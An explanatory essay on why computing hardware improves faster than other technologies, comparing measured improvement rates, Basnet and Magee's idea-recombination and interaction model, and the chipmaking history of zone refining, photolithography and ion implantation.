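# Technological Spillovers and Wide Use as Causes of Fast Improvement in Computing Hardware

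## How much faster computing hardware improves than other technologies

Computing hardware, meaning the processors, memory chips and storage devices that make up a computer, improves unusually fast. A chip gains a third or a half in performance every year, while an electric motor gains about 3 per cent. Economists and engineers cite technological spillovers and wide use as explanations. A spillover happens when people in one field use knowledge that people in another field developed and paid for. Wide use means that many other technologies and industries depend on the same component, so many buyers will pay for a better version.

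The best-known case is the integrated circuit, or chip, a piece of silicon that carries a whole electronic circuit. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, plotted the number of components on chips from 1959 to 1965 and extended the line to forecast a doubling every year, from 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975. The forecast came true, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, and in 1975 Moore revised the doubling time to two years. Engineers have roughly kept to that pace since. In January 2026 the chip designer Nvidia announced Rubin, an AI processor with 336 billion transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing), according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). The increase from 64 to 336 billion is a little over 32 doublings in 61 years, or one about every 1.9 years. The two counts are not quite alike,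 since Moore included resistors and capacitors and Nvidia now joins several pieces of silicon into one processor. But even a tenfold error in either count would change the doubling time by less than three months.

### How to put a number on improvement

A comparison between chips and motors needs a performance measure, a number for how well an artefact does the job that people buy it for. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, give watts per dollar as the measure for solar panels, because a buyer of solar panels cares about power and price. Researchers then collect values of the measure over as many years as they can find and fit an exponential curve:

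q = q₀ · e^(k(t − t₀))

Here q is performance in year t, q₀ is performance in a reference year t₀, and k is the improvement rate. Plotting the natural logarithm of performance against time gives a straight line with slope k.

A technology whose performance grows exponentially at rate k improves by e^k − 1 each year and doubles every (ln 2)/k, or 0.693/k, years. For the number of transistors on a processor chip, k is 0.363, so the count grows by 44 per cent a year and doubles in 1.9 years. For the power that an electric motor delivers per kilogram, k is 0.031, so it grows by 3 per cent a year and doubles in 22 years. Over thirty years, the first rate multiplies performance by about 54,000 and the second by 2.5. Some papers print k itself as a percentage, which can mislead. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, give a range of 3 to 65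 per cent a year across technologies, but these are values of k, and 65 per cent corresponds to actual growth of 92 per cent a year.

Researchers estimate one such rate for each technology domain, meaning the set of artefacts that serve one function by drawing on one recognisable body of knowledge. Batteries, capacitors and flywheels all store energy, but they count as three domains because they use chemistry, electric fields and rotation respectively. Filament bulbs and LED lamps both give light, but they are also separate domains, with rates of 0.045 and 0.362. A single average for lighting would obscure the fact that the LED, which is a semiconductor device like the chip, improved about as fast as the processor.

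### Thirty technologies compared

The fullest set of observed rates comes from a group around the MIT engineer Christopher Magee. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) gives performance over time for domains from milling machines to genome sequencing. The table shows six of them, with growth and doubling columns calculated with the formulas above.

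| Technology domain | Performance measure | Years in the series | Improvement rate k | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 0.432 | 54% | 1.6 years |
| Processor chips | transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Electronic computation | computations per second | 1943–2007 | 0.33 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Photolithography (printing circuits on silicon with light) | area per hour, relative to accuracy | 1962–1986 | 0.24 | 27% | 2.9 years |
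| Batteries | energy stored per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 0.07 | 7% | 9.9 years |
| Electric motors | power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 3% | 22 years |

The median improvement rate across the 30 domains is about 0.15 per year, which means performance doubles in a little under five years. Chips improve at two to three times the median rate and about twelve times the rate of electric motors.

Exponential improvement appears to be common to many technologies, although the article in Communications of the ACM suggests that it is unique to information technology. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, studied the costs of 62 technologies, including beer and offshore gas pipelines, and found the same form of improvement in all of them, but slower outside information technology. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical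 trends in technical performance*, found that an exponential in time fitted all 28 of the domains they examined well. For this reason, many researchers use the name Moore's law both for Moore's own observation about chips and for the general pattern of exponential improvement with time. The general pattern does not explain why k differs between technologies.

Chips do not rank first. Optical telecommunications, which sends data as light through glass fibre, improved at 0.651, doubling in about 13 months. Wireless telecommunications reached 0.504, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), used in hospital scanners, reached 0.475. Memory chips come fourth, and industrial 3D printing and computed tomography (CT) rank just above processors. The dataset splits into two groups, with 13 domains improving at 0.24 or more, 17 at 0.156 or less, and none in between. Almost everything in the fast group stores,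 processes or sends information, or relies heavily on electronics and computers, as a CT scanner does when it assembles an image from many X-ray measurements. An explanation of why chips improve so fast should therefore also help explain fibre optics and MRI, since one that applies only to transistors would leave out most of the fast group. But handling information is not enough by itself to make a technology improve quickly. Electrical telecommunications improved at only 0.143, in a series that runs from 1858 to 1983.

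These rates are estimated from few data points. Triulzi and Magee count 398 observations, an average of about 13 per domain, and fuel cells and 3D printing have only five each. They fitted their curves only to values better than every earlier one, so the rates describe the best artefact in existence rather than the typical one. Where a series was long enough, they also left out the years before 1976 to match the period their patent data cover. Of the 30 series, 27 end before 2010, and the one for photolithography ends in 1986, decades before the machines that print today's chips.

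The measures also differ between technologies. The processor rate is based on the number of transistors, regardless of cost, the solar rate on watts per dollar, and the motor rate on watts per kilogram. Other measurements of the same technologies show how much this matters. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected unit costs for 66 technologies. In their data, hard disks became cheaper at a logarithmic rate of 0.58 a year, whereas Triulzi and Magee, who measured data stored per cubic centimetre of disk, found 0.319. For DNA sequencing, the two rates are 0.84, in a cost series that starts in 2001, and 0.293, in a series that runs from 1970 to 2004. A different measure or period can therefore change k by a factor of two or three. That is enough to change the ranking among the fast domains, so the order of CT scanners and processors is unreliable,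 but it is far from enough to close the gap between chips and motors.

Cost data show the same broad gap between computing hardware and other technologies. The cost of a transistor fell at a rate of 0.50, and that of DRAM, the standard main memory of computers, at 0.45. The cost of solar panels fell at 0.10, close to the 0.095 reported by Triulzi and Magee, and the costs of most of the chemicals fell at between 0.02 and 0.12. Thirteen of the 66 technologies showed no statistically significant improvement. Farmer and Lafond also looked at coal, whose price has had no long-term trend in 150 years.

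Such datasets may also be unrepresentative, because they include a domain only if somebody recorded its performance for decades. The 30 domains hold only about a tenth of the US patents in the period. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) tries to fill this gap by estimating rates for 1,757 domains, but it uses patents alone rather than performance measured over time.

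More recent figures for computing are similar. The usual measure is now price-performance, the computations per second that a dollar buys. It has risen by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which corresponds to a k of about 0.41. The research group Epoch AI estimates growth of 49 per cent a year for the AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent. Even within a single line of chips, the rate depends on what is measured. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre processors on 16-bit numbers, the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s to 2025. Speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing often needs, took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double, and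 the capacity and bandwidth of the attached memory took more than three. Prices at release doubled about every five years, so performance per dollar rose more slowly than performance.

### Two proposed causes

A knowledge spillover occurs when one firm or field uses knowledge made in another without paying its full cost. Spillovers between fields matter most here. Basnet and Magee retell the example of the Wright brothers, who saw that flying is like riding a bicycle because both require active control at every moment. Many rival inventors never made the comparison and so never identified control as the key problem. The brothers then got the idea of moving wing tips from birds and of twisting the wings from windmill vanes. None of this knowledge came from aviation, and they did not have to pay bicycle makers for it. Spillovers could explain fast improvement because research in any one field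 is expensive and limited, but a field that can use discoveries from many others benefits from their research budgets as well as its own. If chipmaking can draw on optics, chemistry and metallurgy more readily than motor-making can, chips should improve faster for the same effort.

A technology is in wide use when it serves as a component or tool in many other technologies and industries. Engineers first built graphics processors, for example, to draw images, mainly for computer games. Drawing images takes a great many simple calculations at once, and so does AI, whose core operation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how these processors became the standard hardware for AI, and the five fastest supercomputers in the June 2025 ranking all contain them. Sales to gamers thus helped pay for hardware that researchers later used for AI. Each new group of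 users adds revenue, which pays for research and better factories, and the better chips make further uses worthwhile. Economists call a technology general-purpose when its improvement prompts innovation in the many sectors that use it, and that innovation prompts further improvement in the technology. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* lists lasers, integrated circuits, computers and the Internet among examples of such technologies.

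That work also notes that one reason for counting chips as general-purpose technologies is that they improved so quickly. This is a problem for the wide-use explanation, because chips may have spread through the economy as a result of their fast improvement, while their spread did much less to speed up that improvement. Electric motors are also widely used, in factories, kitchens, lifts and trains, but their power per kilogram took 22 years to double. Wide use must at least need another condition to produce fast improvement, such as a technology that has a lot of room to improve.

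To test either idea, researchers need some record of who learned what from whom, and most of them use patents. A patent gives an inventor a temporary exclusive right to an invention in return for a public description of it. It also refers to earlier patents on related inventions, and these references are called patent citations. When a patent on a chipmaking machine cites one on a lens, the citation is imperfect evidence that knowledge passed from optics to chipmaking. Researchers can follow citations backward to see what a field drew on, or forward to see which later inventions drew on it. Patents are useful for this because they are public, dated, and span nearly every technical field under common rules. Triulzi and Magee worked with 5.26 million US patents from 1976 to 2015.

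Patent citations are an imperfect record of how technologies borrow from each other. Firms keep some inventions secret, and laws of nature can't be patented, so the record contains no patent for Maxwell's equations, which underlie electronics. Patent examiners add citations to work that the inventor may never have seen, and recent patents have had little time to be cited. Citations across fields are also too common to be strong evidence that spillovers cause fast improvement. Benson and Magee report that about 90 per cent of the citations made by patents in a typical domain are to patents outside it. Motor-makers also borrow from other fields, so the spillover explanation needs evidence that fast-improving domains borrow more, or borrow more useful knowledge.

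Miniaturisation is another possible explanation, besides these two. With every chip generation, engineers shrink each component to about 0.71 of its former length and width, so twice as many fit into the same area. Many economists instead credit rising research effort. Accordingly, *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, makes growth in hardware efficiency depend on research investment and on the efficiency already reached.

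## How combining ideas from many fields can produce exponential improvement

Most technologies improve exponentially, but chips do so about twelve times as fast as electric motors. In 2016 Basnet and Magee built a mathematical model in which these two facts have separate causes. Inventors in the model combine ideas from every field, which makes the total stock of ideas grow exponentially. How much a technology gains from that growth depends on its physics, specifically how many other parts an engineer disturbs by changing one, and how strongly performance responds to a change in size.

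In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman gave a mathematical form to the existing view that invention works by combining ideas. According to *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025), his paper led economists to treat new ideas as the output of a systematic process rather than as unpredictable shocks.

### One pool of ideas for every field

Basnet and Magee separate knowing how nature behaves from knowing how to use it. For example, scientists know that light travelling inside glass reflects completely off the surface if it strikes at a shallow enough angle. Basnet and Magee call a thin glass fibre that uses this effect to carry light from one end to the other an operating idea. The same principle is used in fibre-optic telecommunications, fluorescence microscopy and fingerprinting, so they treat operating ideas as one shared pool, all of which is available to every technology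 domain at once.

Basnet and Magee's model assumes an extreme form of knowledge spillover, in which nobody pays for an idea or waits for it and no field is better placed to receive it. They acknowledge that they leave out secrecy, distance and regulation. In other models, some fields receive more knowledge than others.

The pool grows in steps. In each step every idea takes part, on average, in one attempt at combination. An attempt uses two ideas, so a pool of N ideas allows N/2 attempts. Each attempt succeeds with probability P, and every success joins the pool:

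N(t + 1) = N(t) + P · N(t)/2 = N(t) · (1 + P/2)

The pool therefore multiplies by the same factor at every step, which is exponential growth at the rate

K = ln(1 + P/2)

K is the growth rate of the pool, not the improvement rate k of any one technology. With P = 0.25, a pool of 100 ideas gives 50 attempts and, on average, 12.5 new ideas. K is then 0.118, and the pool doubles about every six steps. In a simulation that began with ten ideas, the pool grew at a rate of 0.116, close to the formula's value.

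For growth to be exponential, the number of attempts to combine ideas must also rise along with the pool of ideas. If inventors made 50 attempts in every step however many ideas they had, they would add 12.5 ideas each time and the pool would grow linearly. Basnet and Magee call their assumption of rising effort critical, and support it by noting that patents, research spending and the number of graduate engineers have all grown roughly exponentially. The model is therefore compatible with the view that rising research effort drives progress, since it assumes rising effort and adds an account of what that effort does.

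Inventors have plenty of combinations to try, at least at first. A pool of 1,000 ideas contains 499,500 possible pairs, and inventors in the model attempt only 500 of them per step. If they attempted every pair, the pool would grow faster than exponentially. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes patents as combinations of technology codes, the labels that patent offices give to kinds of technology. The number of codes has grown only linearly, which slows the growth in patents from faster than exponential to exponential. Both models match observed growth only because combination is limited.

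Using a single value of P for all pairs is a weaker part of the model. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* reports that studies find the benefits of recombination to be highly conditional, so some pairs must be far more promising than others. An average P would work if it stayed constant. But if inventors use up the easy combinations first, P falls as the pool grows, and so does K, which is roughly P/2 when P is small.

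### Why the pool can stall, and how science restarts it

In the model so far, inventors can reuse an idea without limit. They could combine a with b, combine the result with a again, then with b, and count each step as an invention. Basnet and Magee consider this unrealistic, so they allow each basic idea to appear only once in any combination. An inventor can combine (a, b) with c but not with b. An idea is basic if it is the first to put some natural effect to use, as the light-carrying fibre was.

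With n basic ideas, the number of possible combinations is then the number of ways to choose at least one of them:

maximum size of the pool = 2ⁿ − 1

Five basic ideas allow 31 possibilities, ten allow 1,023 and twenty allow 1,048,575. The pool of ideas grows exponentially at first, then slows and stops as inventors run out of new combinations, so its size follows an S-curve. At full speed, a pool that starts with five basic ideas would reach its limit in about 16 steps, and one that starts with ten in about 39.

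The formula also shows why borrowing from other fields helps. If ten fields have five basic ideas each and never exchange any, each can reach 31 combinations, or 310 in total. If they pool their fifty basic ideas, the maximum is more than a million billion. In this model, spillovers do little to speed up growth while many combinations remain, but without them each field would soon stop growing.

New science lifts the cap by supplying new basic ideas. Basnet and Magee simulate ten scientific fields, each with a score for how much it explains. Fields combine in pairs, as operating ideas do, and a new theory replaces an old one if it explains more. A new basic idea appears each time the total score grows by a chosen factor R. Science also depends on technology, because the total score can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of operating ideas. For example, astronomers could not have had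 good telescopes before craftsmen learned to grind lenses for spectacles.

Basnet and Magee varied the initial number of basic ideas and the factor R, keeping P at 0.25. These are the growth rates of the pool in their nine simulations:

| Basic ideas at the start | R = 1.5 (science delivers often) | R = 3 | R = 5 (science delivers rarely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
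| 20 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 |

In seven of the nine cases, the pool of ideas grew at a rate close to 0.118. The other two began with five basic ideas and received new ones slowly, so their pools repeatedly reached the cap and stalled until new basic ideas raised it. Those pools grew at 0.055 and 0.039, less than half the full rate.

The seven good results are a little less reassuring than they look. The pool that started with ten basic ideas at R = 5 averaged a rate of 0.117, but it also began to stall late in the simulation. Each additional basic idea roughly doubles the cap, and the pool doubles about every six steps, so growth at 0.118 can't last unless scientists find a new basic idea about every six steps. Starting with twenty basic ideas should only postpone the stall.

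Basnet and Magee suggest that this resembles history, with centuries of slow, halting technical progress before steady growth began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. The comparison is loose, since no one can count the basic ideas available in 1700. Evidence from recent decades suggests that the cap on combinations is far away. *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems* (2018) cites a study of US patents which found that new technological capabilities were arriving more slowly but the space of possible combinations was "practically infinite".

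Some evidence also supports the idea that each success makes further successes possible. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) examined three areas in which people build things from components, and repeatedly treated a useful pair of components as a new component. After twenty rounds, people could make between 2 and 28 times as many things, depending on the area. This wide range suggests that no single K fits all of technology.

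### How interactions between parts slow a technology down

An idea in the pool improves nothing until engineers build it into an artefact, and changing one part often disrupts others. Basnet and Magee describe this difficulty with a model of falling costs from *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* by McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009; journal publication 2011).

The model describes a technology or production process as a set of components, each with its own cost. One component might be the task of moving a box across a room, which a forklift does at first and a conveyor belt does later. Changing a component also changes the costs of others that depend on it. The number of components that one change affects, including the component itself, is the interaction parameter d. Improvement then proceeds by trial and error:

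1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that a change to it affects.
3. Draw new random costs for all of them.
4. Keep the change if their combined cost is lower than before, and otherwise discard it.

If a technology has one component and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1, the chance that the new cost is lower equals the current cost. About half of attempts succeed at a cost of 0.5, but only one in a hundred succeeds at 0.01, so improvement gets harder as the technology gets better. Interactions between components make improvement much harder, because several new costs have to turn out well together. In the simplest case, the chance of success is proportional to the cost of the affected group raised to the power d, the number of components in the group. Halving that cost halves the chance when d = 1, but divides it by 16 when d = 4.

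After m attempts, the cost is roughly proportional to

m^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γd = 3, each doubling of the number of attempts lowers the cost by about a fifth, which is a common finding in industry. If production stands in for attempts, the formula is Wright's law, the observation that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

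The exponent does not depend on the number of components, so a technology with a million parts can improve as fast as one with ten if its parts are equally independent. But the arrangement of the interactions between components matters. In one simulation with seven components, one component that was harder to improve than the rest gradually came to account for most of the cost. Progress then stopped for long periods and resumed in rare, large steps. Designs improve smoothly when many components are about equally hard to improve, and the steady rise in transistors per chip looks more like that case.

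If the number of attempts grows exponentially at rate K and γ = 1, the cost falls exponentially at rate K/d. Basnet and Magee adapt this result by counting every idea in the pool as an attempt. They also replace performance in the equation with the number of ideas that a domain absorbs, which then grows at rate K/d. This replacement and the omission of γ are modelling choices that don't follow from the cost model. McNerney and colleagues warn that γ is hard to measure and may vary between technologies.

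### Why size matters more for chips

The last part of the model links a design variable to performance. Basnet and Magee write performance as Q = s^A, where s is a dimension of the artefact that engineers can change and A measures how strongly performance responds to it. If A = 2, a 1 per cent increase in s raises performance by about 2 per cent. If A is negative, reducing s raises performance.

For a blast furnace, A is about 1, because output grows with volume, s³, and cost grows mainly with surface area, s², so output per dollar grows in proportion to s. Actual furnaces come close to this. Doubling a furnace's capacity means making it 26 per cent larger in every direction, which raises its cost by about 60 per cent and so gives 25 per cent more capacity per dollar.

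A combustion engine is a similar case, because a larger engine loses proportionally less heat through its walls. Basnet and Magee describe power per volume as rising roughly in proportion to engine size when heat losses are small, but their own formula gives a much smaller effect. Under that formula, an engine that loses a tenth of its gross power as heat would gain only about 1 per cent in power per volume from being 10 per cent larger.

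For chips, the variable is feature size, s, the width of the smallest structures on the silicon. Transistor switching speed is proportional to 1/s, and the number of transistors that fit into a given area is proportional to 1/s². Computation per second and per volume is therefore proportional to s⁻³, so making features 10 per cent smaller raises it by 37 per cent. If engineers also make the layers thinner, the exponent approaches −4. Each chip generation shrinks features to about 0.71 of their former size, so the s⁻³ scaling alone would multiply computation per second and per volume by nearly 2.8.

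### What the formula implies for chips and motors

Putting the steps together gives the improvement rate of a technology domain J, which Basnet and Magee write as K_J:

K_J = (A_J / d_J) · K

Here A_J is the absolute value of the exponent. The pool of ideas grows at rate K, and the ideas the domain absorbs grow at rate K/d_J. The design variable changes at the same rate as the absorbed ideas, and performance changes A_J times as fast as the design variable.

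Suppose that a step lasts a year, so that K = 0.118 a year. A technology like a chip, with A = 3 and d = 1, then improves at a rate of 3 × 0.118 = 0.35 a year and doubles in about two years. A technology with A = 1 and d = 2 improves at a rate of 0.5 × 0.118 = 0.06 a year and doubles in about twelve years. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured the length of a step, the interaction parameter of a chip, or the value of P, and Basnet and Magee give no value of A for electric motors.

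The value of 0.35 is very close to the 0.363 measured for processor chips, but the agreement means little. The measured rate is for transistors per chip, which depends on s⁻², not on switching speed. With A = 2, the formula gives 0.24. Matching the rate of 0.651 for optical telecommunications would require A to be at least 5.5 when K = 0.118. The formula is better suited to ratios between technologies than to absolute rates, because K cancels out of a ratio. Basnet and Magee think d could plausibly range from 1 to about 6. That range, combined with a threefold or fourfold range in A, would allow the fastest technologies to improve about twenty times as fast as the slowest, which is about the spread in the data.

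In this model, spillovers explain why technologies improve exponentially, but not why chips improve faster than motors, since every domain draws on the same pool of ideas and shares the same K. Chips improve faster because miniaturisation gives them a large A and having few interactions gives them a small d. This fits Benson and Magee's finding that domains which used more outside knowledge did not improve faster. The large A helps only while engineers can keep shrinking components, so chips would lose much of their advantage at the physical limits of miniaturisation.

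The formula does not include wide use. Basnet and Magee conclude that rates differ at least partly, and possibly largely, for technical reasons and not because of investment or talent. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that every idea in the pool is tried in every domain, however many engineers work there. The cost model does not need that assumption, because in it cost falls with the number of attempts to improve the technology. McNerney and colleagues list cumulative production, research spending and installed capacity as possible measures of attempts. If chipmakers' attempts grow twice as fast as motor-makers' because chips have more buyers, chips will improve twice as fast at the same d and γ. Benson and Magee found no link between a domain's improvement rate and its number of patents, which counts against this explanation, although patents are a crude measure of effort.

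### Why chip designers can work on one part at a time

In *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2002), the engineer Daniel Whitney gave a physical argument for a low d in chips, comparing them with machines that carry a lot of power, such as jet engines and cars. A microprocessor with 3 million parts took about 300 people three years to design and bring into production, while an airliner with a similar number of parts could take 5,000 people five years. A car, with only about 10,000 parts, needed 750 to 1,500 people for four years.

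Whitney's explanation is that chips process information using very little power. A chip's circuits treat any voltage between 0 and 0.5 as a zero, so small disturbances disappear at the next element. The rotor of a jet engine, by contrast, has to be balanced to within a hundredth of a per cent or it will break apart. Chip elements also draw almost no power from one another, so each behaves the same wherever a designer puts it. Whitney estimates that similar independence in a ship's drive would require connecting a turbine the size of a house to a propeller the size of a small cooling fan. In practice, mechanical engineers have to match the two, so they can't design either on its own.

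Machine parts do several jobs at once, because separate parts for each job would be too heavy or too big. A car's automatic transmission case carries load, holds oil, dampens noise, keeps the gears in position and supports the drive shafts. Changing it to reduce noise may affect all its other jobs. A chip element, by contrast, performs one logical function, and designers can combine millions of tested elements from a library.

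The library also makes miniaturisation cheaper. Whitney notes that chipmakers usually create the next generation of devices by shrinking the ones already in the library, so they can reuse much of the design work. The generation after that tends to need new devices and processes. Few interactions and a large A therefore reinforce each other in chips, although the formula treats them as independent.

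Whitney's argument is about design, but much of the difficulty of chips is in making them. Developing a manufacturing process involves chemical, optical, thermal and mechanical problems all at once, and can take hundreds of people. When Whitney asked people in the industry what made chips hard to design, they usually talked about how hard the chips were to manufacture. Whitney also warns that packing hot components close together brings back interactions across the whole chip. Setting d = 1 for chips leaves out both problems.

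### Testing the interaction effect on 27 technologies

Engineers can use a table called a design structure matrix to record which components of a technology affect which others. Building one requires long interviews, and only one matrix seemed to be available for a technology with a known improvement rate. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, therefore estimated these interactions from the words in patents.

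The researchers read 60 patents and collected 30 words that seemed to indicate a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect. After checking how often each word appeared and what it usually referred to, they kept six: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They then counted these words in the introductory parts of about 100 of the most-cited patents in each of 27 domains and divided the counts by the length of the text.

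If the word count is proportional to d, domains with lower counts should improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the probability of getting it by chance was about 0.002. The rank-order correlation was 0.63. Basnet and Magee also drew 20 random groups of 14 domains each, and the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. This shows that no single domain produced the result, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by all of them.

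A correlation of 0.56 leaves about two thirds of the variation in improvement rates unexplained. Basnet and Magee expect this, because their formula also contains A, which nobody has tested. They estimate that a test of A would need reliable values for at least ten domains. But the numbers for individual domains, in an earlier version that Basnet and Magee (2016) called *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, raise more serious problems. Here are seven of them:

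| Technology domain | Interaction words per 100,000 | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|
| CT scanners | 91 | 0.37 |
| Optical telecommunications | 121 | 0.65 |
| Wind turbines | 131 | 0.09 |
| Solar panels | 133 | 0.10 |
| Integrated circuits | 156 | 0.36 |
| Electric motors | 200 | 0.03 |
| Aircraft | 270 | 0.12 |

Integrated circuits have more interaction words than most other domains, including wind turbines and solar panels, yet they improve nearly four times as fast as either of those two. The count may even understate the interactions in integrated circuits. Basnet and Magee dropped the word "parasitic", which nearly always indicated an interaction, because it never appeared in 12 domains. It appeared often in five, including integrated circuits.

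The correlation of 0.56 also comes almost entirely from the difference between the fast group of 12 domains and the slow group of 15, because the fast group has fewer interaction words on average. Within the slow group the correlation is about 0.4. Within the fast group it is about −0.3, so the domains with more interaction words improved slightly faster, if anything. Neither figure is reliable with so few domains, but together they suggest that the word count mostly separates electronics and information technology from older mechanical and electrical technologies. Any other difference between those two groups would produce a similar correlation.

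Some of the words may also measure something other than interactions. "Fail" appears 99 times in the aircraft patents and 62 in those on filament lamps, compared with 13 in those on integrated circuits. Aircraft designers have to plan for failure to keep aircraft safe, and a lamp that fails has often just burned out.

Even if the word counts are right, they leave most of the gap between chips and motors unexplained. Motors have 200 interaction words per 100,000 and chips have 156, so by the formula chips should improve about 1.3 times as fast. If A were three or four times as large for chips, they would improve four or five times as fast as motors, but researchers observe a factor of twelve. The rest would have to come from something the formula holds equal across technologies, such as how many attempts engineers make each year or how useful ideas from other fields are to them.

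## What chipmaking took from other fields

Chipmakers borrowed ideas from other fields more slowly than Basnet and Magee's model assumes, and the borrowing was often expensive. The model treats every idea as immediately available to every field for free. In one case, an idea was in print for two decades before anyone used it for semiconductors. In another, chipmakers saw no need for a machine that was already on sale.

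Metallurgists, printers and nuclear physicists developed the early versions of chipmaking's basic steps for their own purposes. A chip factory starts with a wafer, a thin slice of very pure crystal, now usually silicon. Engineers print a pattern on the wafer with light, add traces of other elements, called dopants, where the pattern leaves openings, and repeat this for many layers. The dopants change how each patch of crystal conducts electricity, which is how a patch becomes part of a transistor.

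### Pure crystals from metallurgy

In 1939 William Pfann was a laboratory assistant in a metallurgy group at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. To study how lead crystals deform, he needed antimony spread evenly through a bar of lead. Antimony bunches up when the whole bar freezes normally, so Pfann melted a short length, put the antimony into the molten part and moved the furnace slowly along the bar. Ross (1987) recounts in *Zone Refining* that Pfann thought the method too obvious to be new.

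After the war William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, pressed Bell's materials researchers for germanium of unprecedented purity. Many impurities dissolve more readily in molten germanium than in solid germanium, so a molten zone moving along a bar carries them to the end. Pfann went further and passed the bar through a row of heating coils, so that one trip cleaned it several times. The method eventually left about one foreign atom in ten billion. Engineers needed that purity to control a transistor's properties with tiny doses of dopant, which stray atoms would otherwise have outnumbered.

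Silicon needed a different version of zone refining because it melts at 1,415 °C, compared with 937 °C for germanium, and reacts with almost any container. The Computer History Museum's *1951* explains that the Bell chemist Henry Theurer clamped a silicon rod upright at both ends and let surface tension hold the short molten part in place. By early 1955 he had reduced impurities to below one part per billion. Researchers at the US Army Signal Corps and at Siemens in Germany found the same solution independently, so silicon would probably have been purified around then even without Bell.

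In 1928, the Russian physicist Peter Kapitza described melting a crystal one zone at a time. He was interested in growing crystals and apparently missed the use for purification. Pfann later remarked that hundreds of physicists must have read the paper and missed it too. This is difficult to reconcile with Basnet and Magee's shared pool of ideas, because the idea was public for over twenty years but mattered only once someone who understood it also needed to purify a material.

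### Printing with a newspaper resist

In 1950 Eastman Kodak developed KPR, a light-sensitive coating, or photoresist, for making newspaper printing plates, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Negative type photoresist*. Light hardens the coating, and a developer washes away the parts that stayed dark. Makers of printed circuit boards adopted KPR, and in 1955 Jules Andrus and Walter Bond at Bell Labs adapted their technique to silicon. They coated an oxidised wafer with resist, shone light on it through a patterned mask, washed off the unexposed resist and etched openings in the oxide where it was bare. Dopants could then enter the silicon only through these openings. The process, photolithography, let engineers make much finer and more intricate patterns, and every later reduction in feature size has depended on it or a technique derived from it.

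Engineers carried photolithography from firm to firm. Shockley took it with him when he left Bell to start a company in California in 1956, according to SPIE's *Jay Last and the traitorous eight*. The Computer History Museum's *1955* reports that Jay Lathrop and James Nall, who had worked on photolithography at a US Army laboratory, moved to competing firms in 1959, Lathrop to Texas Instruments and Nall to Fairchild Semiconductor. By then, Jay Last and Robert Noyce had built a camera at Fairchild that repeated one pattern across a wafer, so that each wafer gave many identical transistors. In 1961 a division of GCA became the first to sell such machines, and chipmakers could then acquire the technique by buying equipment.

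When production of integrated circuits began in 1960, the resist chipmakers had taken from newspaper printing ruined many chips because it had pinholes or peeled off during development. Kodak brought out an improved resist for chipmakers in 1961, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Development of Negative Photoresist* credits the changes to the experience of Fairchild and other customers. Adopting the printing resist had cost chipmakers little, but the improved version, which they used for the next decade, was partly the result of their own production failures.

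### Doping with particle accelerators

Early chipmakers added dopants by heating wafers in a furnace so that the atoms seeped in, but according to Semiconductor Digest, furnaces could not deliver a precise dose. An ion implanter instead gives dopant atoms an electric charge, accelerates them and fires them into the crystal. Shockley had patented the principle by 1954, but the hardware came from nuclear physics. *Review of Major Innovations in Beam Line Design* (Glavish and Farley, 2019) traces it to places such as Harwell, the British atomic research centre, where researchers used a machine built for separating isotopes to shoot boron and phosphorus into silicon.

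Around 1970 a Harwell spin-out and a Texas company founded by people from a nuclear firm delivered the first production ion implanters. Chipmakers saw little reason to buy one because they still needed a furnace to repair the crystal after the bombardment. The implanter was therefore an added cost, and it was a complicated machine with high voltages and X-rays. Peter Rose, who had run another accelerator company, founded Extrion in 1971 and designed an implanter for factories. It was enclosed in a cabinet, with lead-lined doors where necessary, and was precise enough to justify its price. By 1999 most advanced processors went through more than 15 implantation steps, according to Yarling (1999), in *History of Commercial Ion Implantation*.

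Adapting accelerators to chipmaking then took decades. In 1978 Rose and colleagues started a second company, Nova. Its first machine used a magnet design that physicists had developed for synchrotrons (ring-shaped accelerators). The design shortened the ion beam's path by about 60 centimetres, which let almost the whole beam reach the wafer. Glavish designed the magnet, and a New Zealand firm that had been making ion sources for nuclear laboratories built it.

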